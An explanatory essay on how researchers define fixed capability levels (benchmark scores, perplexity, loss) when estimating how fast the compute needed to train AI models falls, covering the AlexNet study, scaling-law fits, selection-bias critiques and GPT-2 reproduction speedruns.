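# What "the same capability" means when measuring how fast AI training costs fall

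## What it means to hold capability fixed

The amount of computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability has been falling for more than a decade. Researchers usually state this trend as a rate, saying that training a model "this good" takes N times less computation each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development, cites estimates of N from 3 to 60. Some of that spread comes from thin data, and some comes from the ambiguity of "this good". Two models can score the same on one test and very differently on another, so N is undefined until someone specifies what the model trained with less computation has to match.

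"Cheaper" here means requiring less training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the number of operations a dollar buys, which depends on hardware, from the performance those operations yield, which depends on algorithms. Both improve over time, so the dollar cost of reaching a given performance falls faster than the compute required. The fall in compute alone is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for part of it and some authors prefer the term "software progress".

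### Scaling curves and halving times

Suppose a team trains the same kind of model several times, using the same method but more compute each time. Plotting performance against compute gives a rising scaling curve. The team then finds an improvement, such as a better way to filter the training text. In the simplest picture, which Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI drew in a 2026 newsletter, the improvement shifts the whole curve to the left.

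The horizontal size of that shift is how much less compute the new method needs to reach the old performance, and the vertical size is how much more performance it gets from the old amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates both for language models. Only the horizontal size gives a figure like "N times cheaper", because the vertical one is in points of accuracy or whatever else is on the vertical axis. Multiplying actual compute by the horizontal saving gives "effective compute".

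The arithmetic is short. If the compute needed for a level falls by a total factor g over y years, the annual factor is r = g^(1/y). The halving time in months is then

12 × ln 2 / ln r

An annual factor of 3 gives a halving time of about 7.6 months, a factor of 10 gives 3.6 months, and a factor of 60 gives 2.0 months. Halving times can make large differences in the annual factor look small, since the last two are only 1.6 months apart but their annual factors differ sixfold. A halving time of h months corresponds to an annual factor of r = 2^(12/h), so the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in 2024 is 2.8× a year, which people tend to round to 3×.

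### The AlexNet study

For neural networks, this way of measuring began with *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown fixed capability at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. The fixed level was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label is among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They chose this figure, which a standard re-implementation of AlexNet reaches, over the 83.0% reported in the 2012 paper.

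Hernandez and Brown then trained later architectures from scratch, mostly with off-the-shelf code and settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The count is operations per image, times images per epoch (one pass through the 1.28 million training images), times epochs. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, according to figures from its own developers, so it used 44 times less compute in total. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, or fell by about 1.7× a year.

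Some newer and better models did not count as progress by this measure. VGG-11 finishes training well above AlexNet in accuracy, but it used 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's level. The headline 44-fold saving also depends heavily on when AlexNet's training stopped. After 62 of its 90 epochs, AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy, 0.3 percentage points below its final level. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold.

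Choosing a capability level to hold fixed is easier for an image classifier than for a language model, because the classifier has one job. Its developers train it to label ImageNet photographs, and the benchmark measures how well it does that. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), but people use it to write code, summarise contracts or answer medical questions. Pilz and colleagues note that ImageNet tests the task the model trained on, whereas MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions across many subjects, tests something the training did not directly aim at. Prediction error would be the equivalent of AlexNet's accuracy, but hardly anyone wants a language model for its prediction error. Test scores are closer to what people want, but each test covers only part of what a model can do, and scores on different tests may not improve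 at the same rate. "GPT-4-level" could therefore refer to any of several hundred numbers, while "AlexNet-level" refers to one.

Hernandez and Brown found some evidence that rates differ even between single tasks. They estimated a 61-fold saving in three years on English-to-French translation, a halving time of six months, and an 8-fold saving in about a year for the board game Go. Their fastest rate, 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota 2, came from one research group rerunning its own project, and they warn against comparing it with a field-wide trend.

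### Catch-up and frontier progress

The AlexNet study measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after someone first reaches it. At least in principle, this can be measured entirely from past events, using release dates, scores, and estimates of how much compute each model took.

Frontier progress is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the best capability that a given amount of compute can reach. It is far harder to observe than catch-up, because it requires a comparison with a training run that nobody did. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the methods of 2012 until they match the best systems of 2018, with more compute, a bigger network, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The question is how much more compute this would have taken than the 2018 systems used. If somebody had done it, the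 result would now be another data point for catch-up.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which excludes any saving from AlexNet itself. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had managed, so it presumably needed far less compute than a scaled-up version of its predecessors would have. The paper's example of how large such savings might be is enlarging DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. Its guess is that this could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute, or more. Researchers usually estimate such savings by training a family of old-style models at practical sizes, fitting a scaling curve and extending it upwards, so the estimate is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

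In recent language models, the compute used to repeat an old result has fallen sharply, while the best results have improved mostly through more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Among the highest-scoring models, training compute explains 80 to 90% of performance, and the compute used to train the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. The least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold. Including small developers makes the fall close to 8,000-fold, but the paper gives that figure without showing the analysis. The 15% threshold is also low, and a model first reached it in January 2023.

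### Which threshold, and in which direction

Even for catch-up progress, the choice of metric is one of the questions that Anson Ho (2024) leaves open in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a short, self-described "unpolished" note. Language models' prediction error on test text has fallen fairly steadily. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, rose slowly until around 2022 and then sharply after the arrival of FlashAttention, a more efficient way of running one of the model's core operations. Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress would therefore be quite different if they were based on context length.

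Then there is the threshold. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this and checked a second, higher level, that of the 2015 classifier ResNet-50 (92.9% top-5 accuracy). They got a halving time of 17 months, against 16 for AlexNet, which looked reassuring. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, came to a less comfortable result when they estimated halving times on ImageNet for a range of thresholds, this time in top-1 accuracy, where only the model's single best guess counts:

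| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The last row would mean a fall of roughly 250,000× a year, which does not represent the general speed of the field. The measured rate depends on how hard the bar is. Early models can clear an easy bar with somewhat more compute, so little of the progress is attributed to algorithms. If the bar is hard, early models may not be able to clear it however much compute they use, and nearly all of the progress is then attributed to algorithms.

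Erdil and Besiroglu tried to avoid depending on a particular threshold by fitting one statistical model to the whole dataset. They estimated a halving time of nine months, longer than any in the table, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Ho points out that this approach needs a lot of good data, which the field rarely has, and assumes a particular shape of scaling curve that is unlikely to be exactly right.

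His last puzzle is about the direction of the comparison. Progress between 2020 and 2024 can be measured by how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, or by how much less the 2024 methods need to match 2020 performance. The two measures are equal if the scaling curve shifts by the same factor everywhere, but otherwise they can differ, though people often treat them as the same quantity. As an invented example, suppose the 2020 method needs 100 units of compute to reach 2020 performance and 10,000 to reach 2024 performance, while the 2024 method needs 50 and 1,000. The saving is then 2-fold at 2020 performance and 10-fold at 2024 performance.

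The direction of measurement therefore determines which innovations get credit, because some only help at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who shrank a Vision Transformer, a modern image-recognition design, to the compute of a network from 1989 and found that it performed poorly. That design gets no credit when progress is measured downwards, though it may get a lot when progress is measured upwards. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to a case where the same series of models improves by 63% a year against the LSTM, an older type of network, and by 0% against the standard Transformer that replaced it. In 2024, Ho left the question open because reliable experiments were lacking.

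### What could be held fixed, and why it matters who asks

For language models, four main measures can define the fixed level. Loss is a model's average prediction error per token of text, which the first stage of training reduces. A score on a single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) is easy to look up but covers only what is in that set. A capability index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. Usefulness in real work is probably what most people mean by "this good", but it is the hardest of the four to measure.

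The choice affects estimates of how many companies, states or individuals could later train a model that only a few can train today. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a group limited to 10^23 FLOP has a thousandth of the compute it needs. If compute needs fall 3× a year, the group waits 6.3 years. At 10× it waits three years, and at 60× about 20 months. Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI newsletter, is 10× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, which gives this group a wait of between ten years and less than two.

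Barnett argues that as methods improve, a government that bans training runs above some compute threshold has to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring ever smaller clusters of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, this approach would probably stop working. But Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers publish less about their methods than they used to, so an outsider's progress may be slower than the best published rate.

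All of these waiting times depend on how capability was defined when the rate was measured. A halving time for a benchmark score can be used to estimate when the smaller group will be able to match that score. But a regulator wants to know when the group will be able to match what the original model could do, such as help somebody build a weapon. The two dates are the same only if the score was a good measure of that ability.

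## Holding perplexity fixed

Pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, reduces the model's loss. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss on a text is the average over all positions, and perplexity is e raised to that average.

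Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. They average 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. No model can reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary prose, because most sentences could have continued in more than one way. A text's irreducible loss is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on it.

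### What else has to match

Perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, since a standard contract is easier to predict than a poem. The models also have to use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 40, but one tokenizer cuts the passage into 10 whole words and the other into 16 shorter pieces. The first model then has a loss of 4.0 per token and a perplexity of 55, while the second has a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of 12. Dividing both totals by the same count, such as the number of words in the passage, corrects for a difference in tokenizers.

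Perplexity also depends on vocabulary size. A model that gives every word in its vocabulary equal probability has a perplexity equal to the size of that vocabulary. With the vocabularies researchers typically use, that would be about 10,000 on Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, and about 268,000 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the main study that holds perplexity fixed, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used both collections and WikiText-2, which has the same test articles as WikiText-103 but a smaller vocabulary. They gave each collection its own constants in their equation. As a check, they also added a term for vocabulary size, which changed their halving time only from 8.4 months to 8.0.

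Smaller details of training and evaluation also affect perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by around 10%. Switching from whole words to word pieces lowered it by about 30% in one LSTM, and undoing some oddities in how WikiText-103 splits its words lowered it by about 10%. In a re-implementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without enlarging the dataset, cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, algorithmic progress would take nearly four years to produce the same reduction.

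Ho and colleagues think most of these differences are noise or happened only once, and that evaluation practice did not drift by anything like 10% every year. That seems fair for the overall trend, though they accept that the move to word pieces may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models. They also estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context windows was 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. It is debatable whether to subtract this effect, since handling longer contexts is itself partly an algorithmic achievement.

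Perplexity still has advantages. Measuring it only requires running the model over a fixed text and recording probabilities, so nobody has to write questions or grade answers. It also captures small improvements. Every token contributes to the average, so a slightly better model gets a slightly better score, even if both models would fail every question in an exam. And researchers have reported perplexity on the same few texts for more than a decade, so a recurrent network from 2012 and a large transformer from 2023 can go on one chart. Most benchmarks cannot cover such a span because, as Ho notes in his 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, models reach the top scores too quickly.

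### From a scaling law to a halving time

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models from around 200 papers, including 25 models they evaluated themselves. For 231 of these, from 2012 to 2023, they had the data the method needs: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and training dataset size. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, so that a paper with a dozen similar models would not make the estimate look more certain than it was.

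Their starting point is the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which relates loss to model size and data for a single training method:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A bigger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third. To bring in progress, Ho and colleagues suppose that better methods work as if the developer had a bigger model and more data than was really the case:

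N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D gives an "augmented" law, in which loss depends on size, data and date. They fit this to all the models at once. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

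12 × ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) months.

The preprint's central values give a g_N of about 0.06 and a g_D of about 0.90. Compute needs therefore fall by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, halving every 8.7 months. Refitting the equation to 100 resampled versions of the dataset gives a median halving time of 8.4 months.

On these numbers, almost all the progress is in data efficiency. Newer methods may get more out of the same text, or the text may have improved, and the equation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The split between data and parameter efficiency is also uncertain. Neither rate is statistically significant on its own, and Ho wrote in 2026 that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gains from data to parameters. The sum of the two rates is more stable, because resamples that lower one rate tend to raise the other.

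No loss level appears in the halving-time formula, so Ho and colleagues never have to choose a threshold. This is because they assume that progress multiplies N and D by the same factors for small models as for large ones. The scaling curve then shifts by the same factor everywhere, and every loss level has the same halving time. The data barely test this assumption, since versions of the equation that let the exponents α and β change over time, so that the curve can tilt, fit nearly as well. Later experiments comparing LSTMs with transformers suggest that the curve does tilt.

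In the preprint, Ho and colleagues also tried fixing a single perplexity level, as in the AlexNet study. The halving time was 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's level, 5.9 at GPT-2's and 6.9 at Gopher's. The published version changed the Megatron-LM figure to 11.7 months. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these figures, partly because few models qualify at each level. Still, the spread suggests that the threshold problem from image classification also affects language models.

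Extending the eight-month trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Ho and colleagues point out that they don't observe even a 10,000-fold saving in their data. Observing one that large would require a language model trained in 2014 with an amount of compute that few people had at the time. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scale rather than algorithms.

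### One study, several intervals

People usually cite this study for "about eight months", but the interval attached to that number depends on which version they read. The preprint's abstract gives roughly 5 to 14 months, at 95% confidence. The abstract of the version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives 2 to 22 months at 90%. An interval that claims less confidence should normally be narrower, so something else must have changed. The full results show what it was:

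| Version | Equations used | Median halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Interval as an annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Preprint | Ten best | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 1.6× to 256× |
| NeurIPS | Preferred one | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 2.1× to 12× |
| NeurIPS | All those compared | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 1.4× to 133× |

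The preprint's headline interval covers uncertainty within one equation, while the NeurIPS version's also covers differences between the estimates from different equations. The second approach is more honest because several equations fit the data about equally well. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues label the last interval in the table as 95% in the main text but 90% in an appendix. They also say there is reason to be sceptical of the very fast rates at one end of that interval.

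In 2026 Ho restated the result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. He says the interval comes from updated data, while the central estimate is the original one. A small bug was also found in the code, but fixing it changed little. Converting 22 months and 2 months into annual factors gives 1.5× and 64×, so this looks like the NeurIPS interval in different units, with the 95% label restored. The upper figure depends heavily on rounding, since the unrounded 1.7 months would give 133×.

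The median estimate also depends on how one counts training data. The main analysis counts the tokens in the dataset. Counting every token the model saw in training, including repeats, gives a median of 3.5 months when the roughly 90 models with an unknown number of passes are excluded, and 9.1 months when they are assumed to have made a single pass. Both intervals are wide enough to include the main estimate.

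### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

All the equations in the table assume that the quality of a developer's methods depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025) disputes this assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Taken literally, it means that the AI companies Anthropic and xAI and university groups all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Since this is hard to believe, Whitfill adds a hidden quality to each model, the amount by which its methods are better or worse than the trend for its date. The first premise is that part of algorithmic quality is missing from the data.

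That would add only noise if hidden quality were unrelated to model size and data. Whitfill's second premise is that hidden quality is correlated with scale, because developers learn from small experiments how good their methods are and consider this when choosing how much compute and data to use. Someone fitting the equation will then mistake some of the effect of hidden quality for the effect of scale, or the reverse.

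The direction of the error depends on the sign of the correlation:

- If developers with better methods also train at larger scale, large models have a low loss for two reasons, and the fit puts both down to scale. Scale looks more powerful than it is, less of the improvement over time is left to explain, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too slow.
- If developers with better methods train at smaller scale, the opposite happens. Scale looks weak, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too fast.

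Whitfill thinks either is possible. The firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a firm with much better methods might already have the leading model at a modest scale and see no reason to spend more.

Whitfill proves the result, under mild conditions, for a simplified case in which only data matters, and then simulates it. The simulation uses the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, but its losses are artificial, generated with data efficiency growing at 45% a year. When hidden quality and dataset size have a correlation of +0.5, the fitted growth rate is 16.5% a year. When the correlation is −0.5, it is 93%, close to what Ho and colleagues found with the real data. A moderate negative correlation could make progress look twice as fast as it is, although Whitfill warns that the size of the error depends on how much hidden quality varies,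 which he had to assume.

He also makes a tentative guess at the size of the actual bias. Experiments that train many models with one method, so that hidden quality cannot vary, give an exponent on data, β, of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast, and a true halving time of six years would look like eight months.

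This ninefold figure is much less well supported than the argument behind it. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the irreducible loss E, whereas Ho and colleagues' preferred equation leaves E out. Suppose that 1.7 of a loss of 2.0 is irreducible. Doubling the data with β = 0.37 then lowers the total loss by only about 3.4%, which looks like an exponent of 0.05 if E is ignored. The measured effect of time would shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio between the two, which gives the rate of progress, would hardly change. A large gap in β can therefore arise without selection bias. Ho and colleagues doubt that leaving out E explains their low exponent, because adding it back made little difference. But their fitted E came out close to zero, so that check is weak evidence. They think the limited range of compute in their data is a likelier reason, and Whitfill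 calls the factor of nine a first pass.

The general objection still stands. In the 2026 newsletter, Ho conceded that the assumption of equal quality across developers is "clearly false" and called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". More data of the same kind would not fix the problem. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed how much compute developers used without changing how good their methods were.

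### Whether equal loss means equal ability

A halving time for the training cost of reaching a given loss can show when someone could match GPT-4's abilities only if models with the same loss can do the same things.

There is good evidence that models with the same perplexity have about the same capability when they differ only in size and amount of training data. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that pre-training loss predicts performance on downstream tasks (the tasks people test a model on after pre-training) regardless of model size or data size. If that is right, a small model trained on a lot of text should do about as well as a large model trained on less when both reach the same loss.

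The same paper finds that performance on some tasks stays at the level of random guessing until loss falls below a threshold. This makes "nearly the same loss" a risky standard. A cheaper model whose loss is 1% higher than the original's might do just as well on most tasks but still be above the threshold for one that matters. Researchers also can't find all these thresholds in advance by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

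In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models that had almost identical loss but different abilities. They generated artificial text from known sources, such as a random grammar, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained the models until their loss was close to that minimum. The models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next word. To measure ability, the researchers mostly trained a simple classifier on a model's internal representations and tested whether it could recover facts about the text, such as a sentence's grammatical structure.

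At the same loss, larger models did better than smaller ones on downstream tasks, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text tested. Models also kept improving at these tasks after their loss had stopped falling. The starkest case was a model with 235 million parameters, trained with an added objective designed to spoil downstream performance. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained model of the same size, but it scored 42.3% instead of 49.2% on one of the grammar tasks, which was worse than a normal model with 9 million parameters. The proposed explanation is that ordinary training tends towards solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, that these solutions carry over better to new tasks, and that larger models have more room to find them.

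These experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but they provide little evidence of how large the difference is in practice. Getting this close to the minimum loss on real text is currently too expensive, and developers don't deliberately make their models worse. The result about model size is the most relevant to catch-up progress. If a cheaper model matches an older one's loss with fewer parameters, it may be slightly less able. The halving time for loss would then make the compute needed for equal ability seem to fall faster than it does.

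Over a decade of models, changes in training text could matter more than model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model improved greatly on WikiText after its developers added Wikipedia and other good text to its training data, but it did not necessarily improve as much at arithmetic or translation. Part of the gain may have come from training data that looked more like the test.

Holding perplexity fixed can also understate progress. In the 2026 newsletter, Ho discusses an argument by Beren Millidge that most of the recent progress comes from better data, because developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. A model trained on millions of worked mathematics problems could become far better at mathematics without predicting Wikipedia articles any better, and a perplexity study would then show no progress.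 So a model from 2019 and one from 2026 could have the same WikiText perplexity but very different abilities, and the size of the difference would depend on the newer model's training data.

### Why post-training does not show up

Ho and colleagues limit their claims to pre-training. After that stage, developers train a model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or work through problems step by step. This can make the model much more useful but worsen its perplexity, because the model is no longer trained to reproduce the full variety of human text.

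Suppose four continuations are equally common at some point in an article. A well-calibrated pre-trained model gives each a probability of 0.25, for an expected loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Post-training then teaches the model to use one style of answer, so it gives one continuation 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. Its expected loss on the original text rises to 2.29 and its perplexity to almost 10, even though a user who wanted that style of answer would consider the model improved.

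The extra training also takes compute. A researcher who counts that compute will find that the model became less efficient, and one who leaves it out and measures perplexity before post-training will find no change. Both miss the gain from post-training, which may be large. Ho's newsletter lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem before answering, were roughly 10 times more compute-efficient on mathematics and science benchmarks.

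## Holding a score on one benchmark fixed

A study can define "the same capability" as a score of at least s% on benchmark B. Benchmark scores usually go up when post-training makes a model better at answering questions, so a study that uses this definition can count progress that perplexity misses.

The definition also has to include the test conditions, since one model can get very different scores on the same questions. A researcher should state:

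- the prompt, including the format in which the model has to answer
- how many solved examples the prompt contains
- which tools the model may use, such as a calculator or a way to run code
- how many attempts the model gets, and how many of them have to succeed
- how much text the model may write before it answers

A model that solves each problem half the time scores 50% with one attempt. With five independent attempts per problem, and credit for any success, it scores 97% with no change in training compute. The limit on answer length can also change the score. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) raised a default limit of 256 tokens to 1,000 because some models were cut off before they finished their working.

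### Floors, ceilings and the curve between them

On a test with four options per question, guessing gives a score of about 25%, and small models stay near that score over a wide range of compute. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggled to beat chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some did worse than chance because they mishandled the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Scores can't keep rising at this rate, because the maximum is 100%, or lower if some of the official answers are wrong.

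An S-shaped curve describes this pattern:

s = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a + b × log10(C)

Here s is the score, f is the floor, c is the ceiling, C is training compute, and a and b are constants for a given training method. When the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, x is the log-odds of success, ln(s / (1 − s)).

Suppose b is 1, so that the log-odds rise by one for every tenfold increase in compute. A two-point gain from 50% to 52% raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.08, which takes 10^0.08, or about 1.2, times as much compute. The same gain from 95% to 97% raises them from 2.94 to 3.48, which takes about 3.4 times as much.

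Near a benchmark's ceiling, small errors in the scores can greatly change the measured halving time. Suppose two models released a year apart both score "about 96%", and the newer one used a quarter of the compute. The compute needed for that score seems to have fallen 4× in a year, which is a halving time of six months. If the older model's true score was 97% and the newer one's was 95%, the halving time is more than four years. If those scores were swapped, it is about three months. Around a score of 50%, the same two-point gap would leave the halving time between five and seven months.

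Errors of this size are common. On a test with 1,000 questions, a measured score of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93.6% to 96.4%, which covers almost a fourfold range of compute in this example. At a score of 50%, the interval covers less than a twofold range.

Saturation also limits how long a trend one benchmark can cover. Epoch AI notes that before GPT-5 came out, scores were close to 100% on most benchmarks where GPT-3 got a non-trivial score, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU.

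Trends measured over short periods can also be unreliable. In what Ho's Epoch AI newsletter calls the "lines on a graph" approach, a researcher picks a narrow range of scores, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures the slope. There are often only a handful of such models. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho doubts that such a rate reflects real progress.

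### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho also gives a simpler example, comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. The two models took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU.

To convert this difference in score into a difference in compute, Ho looks at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Ho uses that trend to estimate how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, and finds that the compute required fell by around 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to a reduction of between 32-fold and 3,125-fold, so even this seemingly clean comparison leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about 100.

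The two models are also compared under unequal conditions. The newer model can write out its reasoning before it answers, as its developers trained it to do, and this uses more inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model). MMLU came out after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have prepared GPT-3 for it, but by 2025 every developer knew the benchmark well.

The two models also used their training compute differently. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, while GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion. At equal compute, gpt-oss-20b must have trained on nearly 50 times as much text. The extra text may have taught it a lot more about the world, but it also made the training data much more likely to include text that resembles MMLU questions.

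### Training GPT-2 again

Anyone can inspect the code and training runs of public projects that reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019. Two of these projects now compete to reproduce its performance as fast as possible, but they define that performance differently.

The modded-nanoGPT speedrun holds loss fixed. Contestants have to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, according to Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a copy of the project's description from February 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got this loss when he reproduced the smallest GPT-2. Contestants can change the model and the training method, but not the stream of training text. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a second track for the next model size up, with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92.

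Karpathy's nanochat project aims to match the largest GPT-2. It holds a benchmark score fixed and lets contestants choose their own training data. The score, called CORE, combines 22 benchmarks, but the project treats it as a single test.

| | modded-nanoGPT speedrun | nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 size | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
| Fixed level | Loss of 3.28 on FineWeb | CORE score above 0.2565 |
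| Starting point | 45 minutes on 8 H100 chips (2024) | 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips (2019) |
| Record on 8 H100 chips | 77.34 seconds (June 2026) | 2.02 hours (March 2026) |

*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a speedrun record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. In June, Wang (2026) announced a further cut from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. The new time is 35 times faster than Karpathy's 45 minutes. The chips stayed the same, so none of the speedup comes from better hardware.

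Some of the speedup comes from engineering that makes the chips work faster without changing what the model learns. In 2024, for example, an upgrade of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut the record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. But engineering probably accounts for little of the early gain. By February 2025 the training time had fallen 15-fold, and the number of training tokens needed to reach the same score had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

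The halving time depends heavily on the dates chosen. The record halved about every two months from May 2024 to January 2025, but took more than 13 months to halve between February 2025 and June 2026. The slowdown was also uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a long stall near three minutes that ended in July 2025. The early pace, equivalent to a 60-fold improvement a year, probably overstates how fast the field was improving in 2024, because Karpathy's reproduction used an old recipe and contestants could add improvements published years earlier, such as rotary embeddings, which tell the model where each token is in the text.

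For nanochat, the hardware did change. nanochat's *Leaderboard* puts the cost of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 run at about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's CORE score in 3.04 hours for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, algorithms and data, and says 2.5× is probably an underestimate.

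The hourly price of a chip fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.7. An H100's rated peak speed is about eight times that of a TPU v3. By a rough calculation, these two changes make the same computation about 21 times cheaper. The remaining factor of 28 comes from doing fewer operations and keeping the chips busier.

The fall in training compute can be estimated by comparing the number of operations in each run. nanochat's documentation gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for a model that performs as well as GPT-2. At full speed, the 32 chips used in 2019 could have done 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 168 hours, but real training runs never reach full speed. If OpenAI's run managed 20 to 40% of it, which is a guess, training compute fell 12-fold to 24-fold. That is only 1.4× to 1.6× a year, or a halving every 18 to 23 months. So the headline fall of 2.5× a year in dollar cost is compatible with much slower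 algorithmic progress than the 3× a year usually quoted for language models, at least for a model this small.

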